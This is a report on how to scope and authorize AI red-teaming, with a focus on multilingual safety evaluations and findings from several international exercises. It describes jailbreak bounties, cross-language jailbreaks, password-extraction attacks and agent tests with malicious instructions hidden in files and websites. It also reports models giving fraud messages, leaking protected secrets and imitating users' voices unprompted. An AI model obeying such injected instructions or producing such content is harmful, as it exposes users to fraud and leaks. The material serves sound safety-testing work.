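For a fraud message, these levels might correspond to the model agreeing to help, writing the opening lines and finishing the message. Agreement is weak evidence, because a model can agree and then write a warning or something useless. The opening lines are stronger evidence, but the judge still has to guess how the message would end. A finished message is conclusive, but the tester then has text that is usable for fraud.

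Most programmes can probably accept that risk for one scam message. Seeking the extra certainty is much more dangerous with instructions on biological weapons, yet Anthropic's bounty pays more for more detailed and accurate replies, up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. A participant who stopped as soon as the model agreed would have little to submit. Anthropic instead tries to contain the risk through confidentiality. It shares its test questions only with accepted participants, who sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

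Stopping rules are more urgent for agents because they can take actions as well as produce text. OpenAI first had an internal team test a version of Operator without safeguards, with instructions to intervene before the agent could cause real-world harm. The company then added some safeguards and brought in outside testers from twenty countries, together fluent in two dozen languages. It advised them not to prompt Operator to do things that could cause real-world harm.

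An instruction to intervene in time relies heavily on the tester's reflexes, since an agent can send an email with one click. A rule that names the last permitted step is easier to follow. OpenAI used that approach in some of its own Operator evaluations. In one, the agent had to reach the last step of paying for rented computing power. In another, it had to log in to a DNA supplier's website and reach the page for uploading an order.

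A scope document should list the content that is off limits from the start, including anything that is a crime for the testers to make. This list should be separate from the stopping rules, because a stopping rule implies that the tester may begin. The document should also cover what the tester does if the model produces forbidden content unprompted, which is usually to stop, make no further copies and call the designated contact.

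### Stand-in tasks

A proxy task is a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. Operator's outside testers sometimes built mock websites, databases or emails to demonstrate an attack without a real victim. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers' findings may not fully capture the worst real-world risks because of the limits on what they could do. For example, a mock shop might lack a real shop's fraud checks or weaknesses.

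How much a proxy can show depends on how it relates to the dangerous task. If the proxy is a step the dangerous task requires, a system that truly can't do it can't do the whole task either. Success is weaker evidence, because a system that can do one step may still fail at others. In one of its autonomy tests, OpenAI asked an agent to set up a service that would earn money, and it also tested some of the steps separately. GPT-4o, the model Operator was built on, created a cryptocurrency wallet in 86% of runs but never completed the full task.

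Failure can also mislead, because a system may fail the proxy for reasons that have little to do with the danger. Operator, which worked from screenshots and often misread long strings of characters, created the wallet in only 10% of runs. In one of the biology tests, it had to find a published genetic sequence and report the first letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but got the letters wrong each time, so it scored zero. An agent that read screenshots more accurately could have passed without knowing any more biology.

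Better instructions can also help a system succeed at a proxy task it previously failed. When OpenAI gave Operator more detailed prompts, its success rate on one software step rose from 0% to 90%. Failure on a necessary step is therefore reassuring only if testers have tried hard to help the system succeed.

Harmless proxies are much less useful for testing refusals. A model has no reason to refuse a harmless request, so a polite payment reminder in Swahili would show that it can write persuasive Swahili, but not whether it would write a fraud message. Testers could make the real request, stop when the model agrees, and measure its skill on the payment reminder. This assumes the model would be equally good at both tasks, which is doubtful because replies that get past a model's safeguards are sometimes useless. Generating the real output is probably worthwhile for fraud messages, but for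 weapons it may be better to accept a less certain answer.

### Narrow and open-ended scopes

Evaluators disagree about how tightly a scope should define the harms. A narrow scope limits what testers have to see, and whoever signs it knows roughly what the testers will produce. It also makes results easier to compare. In OpenAI's 2026 contest, for example, everyone attacks the same five questions on the same model, so it is fairly clear what a win means.

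Nobody can list a harm they haven't thought of. People testing GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A list of forbidden requests would be a poor way to find that problem, because no request caused it. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming practitioners, describes a team that worked from a predetermined list of keywords, which limited the harms it could assess. Such a team could report steadily improving results while missing any harms outside its list.

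Feffer and colleagues tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of precision, which gave 45 sets. The broadest level might name physical harm, the middle one loss of life, and the narrowest a particular way of causing it. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers ran every attack against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 runs.

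The broadest and narrowest instructions led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples of harm also did better, while those with explicit definitions of harm did worse. The same patterns appeared when a frontier model served as attacker and target.

The experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because it measured how often attacks succeeded, and open-ended scopes are mainly meant to find harms that nobody listed. The attacker was also a language model, and people may respond differently to the same instructions. But the result counts against a moderately specific brief as a compromise, since it may be too restrictive for exploration and too vague to help with a particular harm. The findings on examples and definitions are less certain because those features came with the five original sets of instructions, which makes their effects harder to separate from other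 differences between the sets.

If giving testers full definitions makes their attacks less successful, scope writers face a trade-off, because testers need to know what they are allowed to produce. A programme could give the full definition to its judges and a looser brief to its testers, but the testers would then be more likely to exceed their authorization. Where the permission is narrow, it is probably better to give testers the full definition and accept fewer successful attacks.

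OpenAI may treat a flaw outside its safety bounty's listed categories as in scope, case by case, if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a clear fix. This is a reasonable way to decide whom to pay, but it works badly as a source of permission because researchers learn whether their work was in scope only after they have done it.

The Japan AI Safety Institute prefers a comprehensive test before release and allows narrower tests of particular threats afterwards. It also says testers should revise prepared attacks when they discover something new. Many programmes could get most of the benefits of both fixed prompts and exploration by splitting the test in two. One part would use fixed prompts and produce the published failure rate. The other, smaller part would let testers explore. Its results would be reported separately because testers who are free to pursue whatever works will find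 more failures.

### An invented scope for fraud messages in Swahili

Before launching its chat assistant in Kenya and Tanzania, a hypothetical company wants to know whether the assistant will write fraud messages in Swahili. The company developed the model and runs it on its own servers, and its head of safety has signed the scope document.

| Part of the scope | Invented terms |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 of the assistant on a test server, with all safeguards on and no ability to send messages |
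| Harm | Messages that use deception to get money or account details |
| Methods | Prompts typed by people, with up to two follow-ups in each conversation |
| Fixed part | 60 prompts, each used to start five separate conversations |
| Exploratory part | 40 more conversations on any kind of fraud |
| Stopping point | The first complete fraud message ends the conversation, and testers may not ask for improvements |
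| Forbidden | Asking for real people, real organizations, or working links, phone numbers or account numbers; contacting anyone outside the team about an output |
| Dates | 2 to 13 November 2026 |
| Contact | The duty manager, by telephone, before the tester sends another prompt |

The fixed prompts cover four types of fraud, with 15 prompts each: false bank alerts, relatives in need, job offers and prizes. That makes 60 prompts and 60 × 5 = 300 conversations. Each conversation can contain three replies, one to the original prompt and one to each of two follow-ups, for up to 900 replies. The exploratory part can add 40 × 3 = 120, for a maximum of 1,020. Without follow-ups, the maximum would have been 340. Someone approving the scope could easily miss that the few words under "Methods" allowing follow-ups triple the amount of material.

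The stopping rule ends each conversation at the first complete fraud message, so the testers can collect at most 340 such messages. If 10% of the fixed conversations produce one, that makes 30 fraud messages from the fixed part. Those 30 conversations take one to three replies each, and the other 270 take three each if the testers use every follow-up, for a total of 840 to 900 replies. At two minutes per reply, one Swahili reader needs 28 to 30 hours to check them.

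The company also has to decide whether to report the success rate per conversation or per prompt. If every conversation has a 10% chance of producing a fraud message, the chance that a prompt succeeds at least once in five conversations is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Both figures are correct, but the board will find 41% much more alarming.

The 10% figure has a margin of error too. If all 300 conversations were independent, the usual 95% margin would be

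1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points either way. But conversations that start from the same prompt are likely to go similarly. If all five always ended the same way, the test would have only 60 independent results, and the margin would be 7.6 points. Using 300 different prompts once each would probably give a more precise rate for the same amount of harmful material. It would also take much longer to write the prompts, and the company wouldn't learn how reliably any one of them works.

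During the test, the duty manager has to decide three borderline requests.

One tester wants to name a real Kenyan bank, because fraudsters do. The manager refuses, since the scope forbids real organizations, and the tester invents a bank. This makes the test less valid, because the assistant may be more cautious, or more convincing, when given a name it recognises. The company should therefore state in its report that all the banks were invented.

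Another tester wants the assistant to write an aggressive message to someone who really owes money. The manager refuses this as well, because the message involves no deception and so falls outside the definition of fraud. The exploratory part doesn't permit it either, because it covers only other kinds of fraud. The tester can propose harassment as a category for the next test.

During a permitted conversation, the assistant adds a telephone number that looks real, and the tester's last request is to ring it to find out. She has done nothing wrong so far, because she didn't ask for the number. But the scope forbids contacting anyone outside the team about an output, and whoever answers may have no connection to the test. The manager refuses, ends the conversation and asks the company's privacy staff to find out whether the assistant has revealed someone's personal details.

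## How the target language changes the scope

Suppose a head of safety signs a scope that permits a limited amount of one kind of harmful material in English, and a colleague then replaces "English" with "Swahili". The limits on systems, dates and attempts would still make sense. The description of the harm might not, because it relies on a shared sense of which words insult people, which subjects are dangerous and how people normally write. Someone who knows Swahili has to work those out again before the head of safety can know what she is permitting.

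### Words and harms that don't translate

The same word can be harmless in one place and a slur in another. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "banana", which some people in South-East Asia use to disparage people of Asian descent who they think have abandoned their culture for Western values. It also mentions a vulgar Chinese word that can be an insult or a compliment to someone with remarkable talent. A list of banned words translated from English would miss "banana", and banning the Chinese word would also block its use as a compliment.

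Incitement is harder still, because a remark about a neighbouring group may seem dangerous only to readers who know the local politics. AfriHate contains about 75,000 items in 15 African languages and documents hate speech tied to regional political conflicts. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a review of 37 test sets, reports that AfriHate was built using native annotators and culture-specific keywords. A tester with permission to elicit incitement in English would need similar help to recognise it in Hausa.

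Some harms have no English equivalent. IndoSafety, a test set for Indonesian languages, has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. None of them appears in either of two widely used lists of harms, one from the industry consortium MLCommons and the other from Meta's filter model Llama Guard. Swapping local names into an English test doesn't add the missing categories. Mustafa and Wu criticise one data set that replaced US Social Security numbers with India's Aadhaar numbers but kept the Western categories.

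If a programme's policy omits these categories, its testers have no clear permission to explore them, and a judge who follows the policy will mark the output as safe.

FLAMES, a Chinese test set that draws on values such as harmony and benevolence, suggests that cultural content might greatly affect how often attacks succeed. 53% of its attacks on ChatGPT succeeded, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two other Chinese test sets. But those two also used simpler prompts, so cultural content can't explain all of the difference.

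### What counts as one language

Arabic speakers use a formal written standard and many regional dialects, which differ substantially in vocabulary and grammar. Singaporeans may combine English, Malay, Hokkien and Tamil in one sentence. If a scope names only "Arabic" or "English", testers will probably use the standard written form, which may not be how customers write.

IndoSafety's builders found that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies substantially more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Filters can be just as uneven. One filter scored 78.89% on Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2.32% on Tamil, which people in the same country use on the same platforms. (The score, called F1, combines the share of harmful content that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

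Mustafa and Wu found that 18 of the 27 safety test sets in their review did not really account for dialects or mixed languages. That count is approximate because two raters who scored a sample of the sets often disagreed on this point.

Mixed-language text can make attacks more successful and cause filters to block harmless requests. One study in the review found that attacks mixing languages within a sentence succeeded 46.7% more often than attacks in English alone. In the same study, filters that block text that is statistically unusual for the model blocked 97.9% of harmless mixed-language requests and 87.1% of harmless Bengali ones. Such a filter would look very safe in a test made up entirely of attacks. A scope should therefore include harmless requests in each language or language mix, which are easy to authorize because the right answers contain nothing harmful.

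Each variety also adds to the material that testers produce. The hypothetical Swahili test allowed 340 conversations. If the company repeats it in informal Swahili and in Swahili mixed with English, it will have 1,020 conversations and up to 3,060 replies. At two minutes per reply, reading them all would take 102 hours, and the reader has to know all three varieties. The scope should list the varieties so that the person approving it knows how many conversations she is authorizing.

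### Whether safeguards weaken outside English

Many researchers expect safeguards to be weaker in low-resource languages. In the original MultiJail tests, which used 315 English requests translated into nine other languages, models gave harmful replies about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the same requests on newer models and found a less consistent pattern.

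The researchers tested 61 configurations from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as how randomly it chooses words. Each configuration received all 3,150 prompts ten times, producing about 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 graded the replies, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 300. They agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether a reply was safe about 93% to 97% of the time. But native speakers helped only with Chinese, Thai and Bengali. For other languages, including Swahili and Javanese, the researchers relied on Google Translate.

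Overall failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, consistent with the earlier work. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 versions of Grok and all four of DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that Grok failed to understand the request in only 2.2% of its replies, too few to explain why it seemed safer in Bengali. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, though they were not all the same ones. The researchers can't explain the reversal. Their figures also don't mean that a third of all models are weakest in English, because many of the 61 configurations are the same model with different settings.

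To separate the possible causes of failure, they borrowed a statistical model from exam testing. The probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is

σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. On the left, θ is the model's general safety and δ adjusts it for the language. On the right, β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The multiplier α reflects how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

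In an invented case with α = 1, θ = 2, and β and δ both zero, the model responds safely in English, where γ and τ are zero by definition, with probability σ(2), or about 88%. If γ is 0.3 and τ is 1.2 in Javanese, that probability falls to σ(0.5), or about 62%. Most of the drop comes from this prompt's particular difficulty in Javanese (τ), so general safety training in Javanese might not fix it.

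Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the prompts they compared were harder in Javanese than in English, after allowing for each language's general difficulty. The figure was 34% for Swahili and between 17% and 27% for the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons. A programme that samples only one or two categories in Javanese could easily miss the weak ones.

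Replies in low-resource languages also varied more when the researchers repeated a prompt, so an authorization for those languages should allow more attempts per prompt.

The English results are a good reason to keep English in every comparison. A programme that assumed English was the safest language and tested only the others would have missed Grok's largest weakness. Relying on an average across languages would be equally unwise. Yong and colleagues recalculated results for some older models and found that Vicuna averaged 69.3 for harmlessness but scored only 18.4 in Bengali.

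### Translated and native-written tests

Most of this evidence comes from translated prompts. Researchers translate prompts so that they can compare the same request across languages, but translation may change the request.

Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of the translated prompts. The raters found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with notable problems, or 11% in total. One mistranslation turned a request about stealing a car into a request about warming it up. A helpful answer to that request doesn't test the safeguard against theft. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but the worst mistranslations were over-represented among the extreme values.

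Even an accurate translation can change the request. Native speakers examined 30 accurately translated prompts with extreme results and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned American institutions or slurs, and five differed in tone, for instance by sounding less threatening. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues treat culture as a plausible but unproven cause.

Translation also brings in another supplier, with its own rules and risk of leaks. Researchers building a Chinese and English test set switched from ChatGPT to Baidu Translate because ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe material and sometimes altered unsafe answers.

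Native speakers can write the tests instead. For BengaliMoralBench, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items on subjects such as the difference between obligatory and voluntary charity in Islam, which an English ethics test would be unlikely to include. But this approach is slow and expensive. AfriHate required more than 20 institutions, and another project paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt prompts into 28 languages. Using native speakers also doesn't guarantee a representative test set. About two-thirds of the contributors to an Arabic test set covering eight countries came from Egypt.

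Native-written prompts also have no exact counterpart in other languages. If a model fails 10% of the Bengali prompts and 5% of the English ones, the Bengali prompts may have been harder. Programmes that can afford both should use checked translations to compare languages and native-written prompts to find what the translations miss. The authorization should cover the writers too, because composing a harmful request may break their employer's rules even before anyone sends it to a model.

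### How the Frontier Model Forum would choose languages

Nobody can test a model in depth in all of the world's 7,000 or so languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, sets out how to choose among them. It covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

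The Forum wants developers to choose languages by risk. They should consider how many people speak a language, whether it adds a new language family or script, and whether it is low-resource. They should also consider where threat groups are active and how likely attackers are to exploit weak safeguards in that language. A language with few customers could therefore be a higher priority than a widely used one.

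It then suggests three tiers. The first would provide full evaluation capability for high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of threat actors, diversity of language families and scripts, and available resources. The second would provide basic capability for additional languages. The third would set a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages and direct research money to where it is most needed.

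The Forum doesn't say how much testing each tier involves or which languages belong in it, and its criteria can conflict. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, which is a strong argument for the first tier, but researchers commonly class it as low-resource, which suggests the third. A developer could defend either choice, so it should publish its reasons along with its list.

The Forum recommends a broader threshold for jailbreaks and other adversarial testing, so that more languages qualify. Ordinary testing can be limited to the languages customers use, but attackers can use any language the model works in. A company launching only in Kenya might therefore need to test languages that few Kenyans speak.

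Multilingual testing is hard to staff. The Forum wants native speakers to carry out the attacks, and it wants design and grading to combine native fluency with expertise in the weapon or cyber risk concerned, but it acknowledges that such people are scarce. A workable scope might list the languages for the fixed tests and allow exploratory testing in any language for which the programme has a qualified reader. Without that condition, testers could collect dangerous material that nobody on the team can judge.

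The Forum also argues that tests in these fields should measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available resources. Checking whether the model obeyed its policy is not enough. Testers need a baseline of what people can do without the model, given their expertise, time and tools. The Forum calls for a separate baseline for each target language, using web searches and reference material in that language.

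Suppose people complete 30% of a harmless proxy task with the model's help in either English or Javanese. Using only web searches, they complete 20% in English and 5% in Javanese. The model's uplift is therefore 10 percentage points in English and 25 in Javanese. The Javanese figure overstates the danger from someone who also reads English, so the programme has to specify which kind of attacker it covers. English-only tests can also understate what a model offers, because some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages.

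The Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately in each language, and breaking down the results by language, dialect or script, type of harm, elicitation method and disagreement among raters.

### What companies have promised and tested

Companies that joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, announced at India's AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026, agreed to strengthen evaluations across languages, cultures and local contexts. *India's AI Trajectory* (The Asia Group, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI.

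In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) says the language promise covers underrepresented languages, especially in the Global South, and is meant to make models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets. The commitments are voluntary. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, but neither Nolan nor The Asia Group mentions a minimum number of languages or a requirement for adversarial testing. A company could plausibly keep the promise by checking how well its model answers health questions in Hindi, without testing whether it refuses harmful ones.

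Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the New Delhi commitment a massive step forward but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want local experts to help design and carry out the evaluations, and companies to publish the results. They also object that current access schemes let companies choose their own evaluators, which the commitment doesn't appear to change.

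Developers' reports show how much language coverage can vary. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes single-turn safety tests in English only, although this was an abridged evaluation for an incremental 2025 release. For Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, Anthropic tested seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian) and found minimal differences between them. This is encouraging for those seven but weak evidence about Swahili or Javanese. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models with published system reports and found that 20 supported many languages, but the reports for only five described both safety training and red-teaming in more than one language.

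### Two hard cases

In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an answer about biological materials may carry little risk in a country that controls access to them but be real help to an attacker in a country that doesn't. If a programme defines harmful content as anything that gives an attacker meaningful assistance, whether that answer counts as harmful depends on the country.

The language of an answer doesn't reliably show which country's regulations are relevant. People speak Swahili in several countries with different regulations, and anyone can translate an answer. A programme could set its threshold by the least regulated country where the product is available, but this would let one country's weak controls restrict students and scientists everywhere else. That restriction is probably justified for biological weapons, since a single mistake could be very serious. For lesser harms,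 it would be better to set an ordinary threshold and have judges record where the answer would be more dangerous. Either way, testers should handle the output according to the worst case, because copies can cross borders.

In the other case, a tester asks for a speech in a regional language of Indonesia that peacefully argues for the independence of the region where the language is spoken. IndoSafety counts regional separatism as a safety category, but a global policy concerned with violence would probably treat the speech as ordinary politics.

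A native speaker can explain why a peaceful separatist speech might inflame a local conflict but can't settle whether a model should refuse to write it. Many people in the region may want to make that argument, and a government that opposes them has an interest in calling it harmful. The speech might also be illegal in some places, but that doesn't determine whether the programme's policy forbids it. The programme could test the request without deciding whether the model should refuse. It could report refusals of peaceful separatist speech separately from safety failures, so that readers see what the model does without having to accept that refusal is the safe answer.

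### One global policy or many local ones

The separatism case is the best argument for a single global policy. If local authorities write the definitions, a developer may end up measuring how well its model protects governments from criticism. A global policy gives every tester the same rules and makes results easier to compare. It also costs less, which matters when most languages have no dedicated safety tests.

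Global policies aren't neutral, however. Mustafa and Wu found that the dominant harm categories came from Western policy settings and that developers applied them elsewhere with little adaptation. These categories are therefore most likely to omit the problems of the people least represented in writing them. Local rules can also prevent unnecessary refusals. For example, a reviewer who knows the Chinese word for talent won't mark it as abuse.

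Mustafa and Wu do not conclude from this that harm is relative to culture. Cheating a pensioner out of her savings is wrong in every language, but the message that would deceive her differs from place to place. Their distinction suggests that a global policy can reasonably define the serious harms that apply everywhere, such as fraud and help with weapons, while local speakers supply the examples, the slurs and the ways people disguise a threat. They can also propose new categories, but the programme should ask who would be harmed before accepting them.

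Under this arrangement, the scope should still name someone with final authority. If a Kenyan reviewer and the developer's head office disagree about whether a message is incitement, the tester can't follow both, and should stop at the stricter reading until that person decides. The programme should also record the disagreement, because a reviewer whom head office routinely overrules isn't really writing local policy.

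## What international multilingual exercises permitted and found

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes digital industries, ran an exercise with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Local speakers from across Asia defined a harm and then looked for it in their own languages. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies took part in person in November. They represented China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries joined online in December.

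The harm was cultural bias, meaning stereotypes about traits such as gender, region, religion and wealth. IMDA started from the categories of an American bias benchmark. The specialists then gave examples from their own countries and voted on which categories mattered most there. The final list had four shared categories and an open one for local concerns, such as caste in India, physical appearance in South Korea and bias against young people in Vietnam. The American benchmark has no category for caste. In the regional-language tests, graders upheld 77.3% of the reports in the open category, a higher share than in any other category, so adding local concerns was probably worthwhile.

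### Ordinary questions only

The specialists tested Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. Each country got three of the four, under code names. IMDA told participants to imitate ordinary users. For example, they could ask how to raise a worry about a colleague who might become pregnant, but they could not request a story in which a woman fails because women are less capable. IMDA also ruled out hacking and prompt injection (slipping in instructions that override a model's original ones). A success on the first prompt earned three points, and one that took four or more prompts earned none.

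These limits were less clear than they sound. In its instructions, IMDA gave tips for getting past content checks and acknowledged that permitted prompting might look like hacking. Some participants forced a model to choose which of two ethnic groups was more likely to commit crimes. IMDA later suggested that the model might be picking whichever group came first, which testers could check by reversing the order. IMDA concluded that bias is "not uncommon" in everyday use, but few everyday users would ask a question like that.

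To claim a success, a participant flagged a reply and gave a reason, and a trained annotator accepted or rejected the claim. In the November tests, annotators accepted 408 of 829 flagged replies in English (49.2%) and 927 of 1,380 in regional languages (67.2%). IMDA treats the difference as a sign that safeguards against cultural bias may be weaker outside English.

But these rates are shares of flagged replies, and IMDA doesn't report how many prompts participants tried. If they had tried 2,000 in English and 5,000 in regional languages, 20.4% of the English prompts and 18.5% of the others would have succeeded, making English look slightly worse. The graders also differed, with IMDA's staff and associates scoring the English replies and an annotator from each country scoring the regional ones. In the regional round, IMDA also encouraged participants to retry prompts that had failed to produce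 bias in English, which makes the numbers of successes hard to compare.

IMDA gives no figures for individual languages. It reports relatively high success rates in Korean, Malay, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, and significantly worse performance than in English in every regional language except Mandarin and Hindi. Elsewhere it cites the large differences in success rates between countries as evidence that annotators had different ideas of bias. Weaker model performance and differences between annotators may both have affected the success rates, but the data can't separate their effects.

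Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. One participant flagged a reply that suggested only cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. IMDA thinks this may not deserve a penalty, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region. A Thai participant gave the model a false, insulting meaning for an idiom, and the model repeated it. The reply may reflect poor knowledge of Thai more than a failed safeguard.

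People in the exercise could easily get biased replies from these models. Annotators accepted 1,335 replies from a half-day of testing, and 86.1% of those took a single prompt. In the online round, which added Tamil, they accepted 1,887 of 3,104 replies.

### The same prompts in ten languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, used a more controlled design in a joint exercise that finished by February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the language tests, and the UK led a separate set on cybersecurity. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarizes the exercise, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the language tests.

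The network tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Its members used human and machine translation to produce more than 6,000 new translations, and native speakers checked the results. The full set for one language had 699 prompts: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were deliberately harmless. The Cantonese set had only 148 prompts and the Farsi set 248.

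Singapore ran each prompt once on each model for the main results, so a full set produced 1,398 replies. A language model graded the replies first, then human annotators did, and the human grade stood where the two disagreed. An acceptable reply had to be both relevant and safe.

The average acceptability rate was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which was which. Most other languages did slightly worse than English, but all were within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of it. On privacy, however, English trailed the best other language by about 8 points on one model and 14 on the other.

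French and English were only about one point apart overall, but the differences were larger within categories. Both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French than in English on jailbreaking, and 6 to 8 points better on one set of questions about private information. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points in a single category.

Jailbreaking produced the clearest language gap. The Japanese team found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. With 251 prompts in each language, sampling error is about 8 points either way, far less than the 37-point gap. On the other model, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. The Korean team found 127 cases where an attack worked in only one language, 98 in Korean and 29 in English.

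However, these failures were often mild. In a typical test, the prompt contained an invented password and an instruction not to reveal it, and the attack succeeded if the model revealed it. The network also put the system's instructions and the user's message into one prompt, although a developer would normally keep them separate. The results therefore show that the models followed protective instructions less reliably in Japanese and Korean, but they do not show how often a finished product would give dangerous advice.

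### What the translations were measuring

Models often replied in a different language from the prompt. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. More than 75% of one model's replies to Telugu prompts were in English. A Telugu score may therefore show how well the model handles Telugu questions but reveal little about the safety of its Telugu writing.

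A model could also be rated safe because it understands a language poorly. The Canadian team reports that many Telugu replies counted as harmless because they were irrelevant to the question, even though acceptable replies were supposed to be relevant. The network added a "not applicable" label during the exercise, which should help in later tests. But a model that understands Telugu better could then appear less safe, because it would start answering harmful requests that it used to misunderstand.

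Small translation choices sometimes changed the request. An English prompt about forging handwriting became a Malay prompt about copying it, which sounds more innocent. The Farsi prompts were all in formal language. The Telugu translators worked partly from English versions of Japanese prompts, so any mistake in the English carried over.

The Canadian team translated prompts for Hong Kong readers but judged the replies as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The change of country invalidated one prompt, which assumed that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was still in copyright. The poem's Canadian copyright had expired at the start of 2016, so a model could provide it there without infringing copyright. A scope for intellectual property tests should name the country whose law applies as well as the language.

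### Where people and the automated judge disagreed

The automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese replies, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin, 8.9% of Farsi, 8.3% of French and 6.7% of Korean. The other four languages had rates of 5% or less. Japanese had the highest rate even though it has far more text available for training than Swahili, so a programme can't assume a judge will be reliable in every widely written language.

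The French team reports 97% agreement on whether replies were acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with an overall disagreement rate of 8.3%. The team found more disagreement over whether a reply counted as a refusal, so the overall figure may combine the two questions. Vij and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy in their main text.

The Japanese team published enough detail to show which mistakes the judge made. The table covers 400 replies from each model to Japanese prompts on privacy, intellectual property and crime, with percentages calculated from the team's counts.

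| Japanese replies | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable replies the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable replies the judge missed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable replies the judge wrongly failed | 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate according to people | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| Failure rate according to the judge | 10.3% | 2.8% |

On Model 2, the judge's acceptability ratings differed from the human ratings in fewer than 5% of cases, yet the judge missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable replies. Overall agreement stayed high despite these misses because most replies were acceptable. A programme should therefore report how many real failures its judge catches in each language.

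The Japanese team thinks the judge shows promise for screening because it raised no false alarms. It is useful for finding some failures quickly, but it is a poor way to decide which replies people can skip, because about half of Model 1's failures would go unread.

The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that began with a warning and then helped. The judge often treated the warning as sufficient. It also had problems in particular languages. In Farsi, for instance, it missed refusals in the middle of a reply, and it judged similar stories differently when the hero had an Afghan name in Farsi and a Western one in English.

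Human grades aren't a perfect standard either. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and some changed their minds when they read the same reply again. The Cantonese annotator questioned a guideline under which a reply was acceptable because it included a warning, even though it gave useful details for making fake videos of a public figure. For most languages, the network had few annotators and did little cross-checking.

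The annotators could also see the judge's grades and the model's name, and the Japanese team recommends hiding both in future. If annotators tended to go along with the judge, the published disagreement rates understate how often they would have disagreed on their own.

### Agents with simulated tools

The network later tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The network dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. A separate UK-led cybersecurity strand studied how settings such as randomness and access to tools affected results.

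Some tasks were explicit requests to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others paired a harmless request with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or website that the agent had to read. The leakage tests also included harmless requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password.

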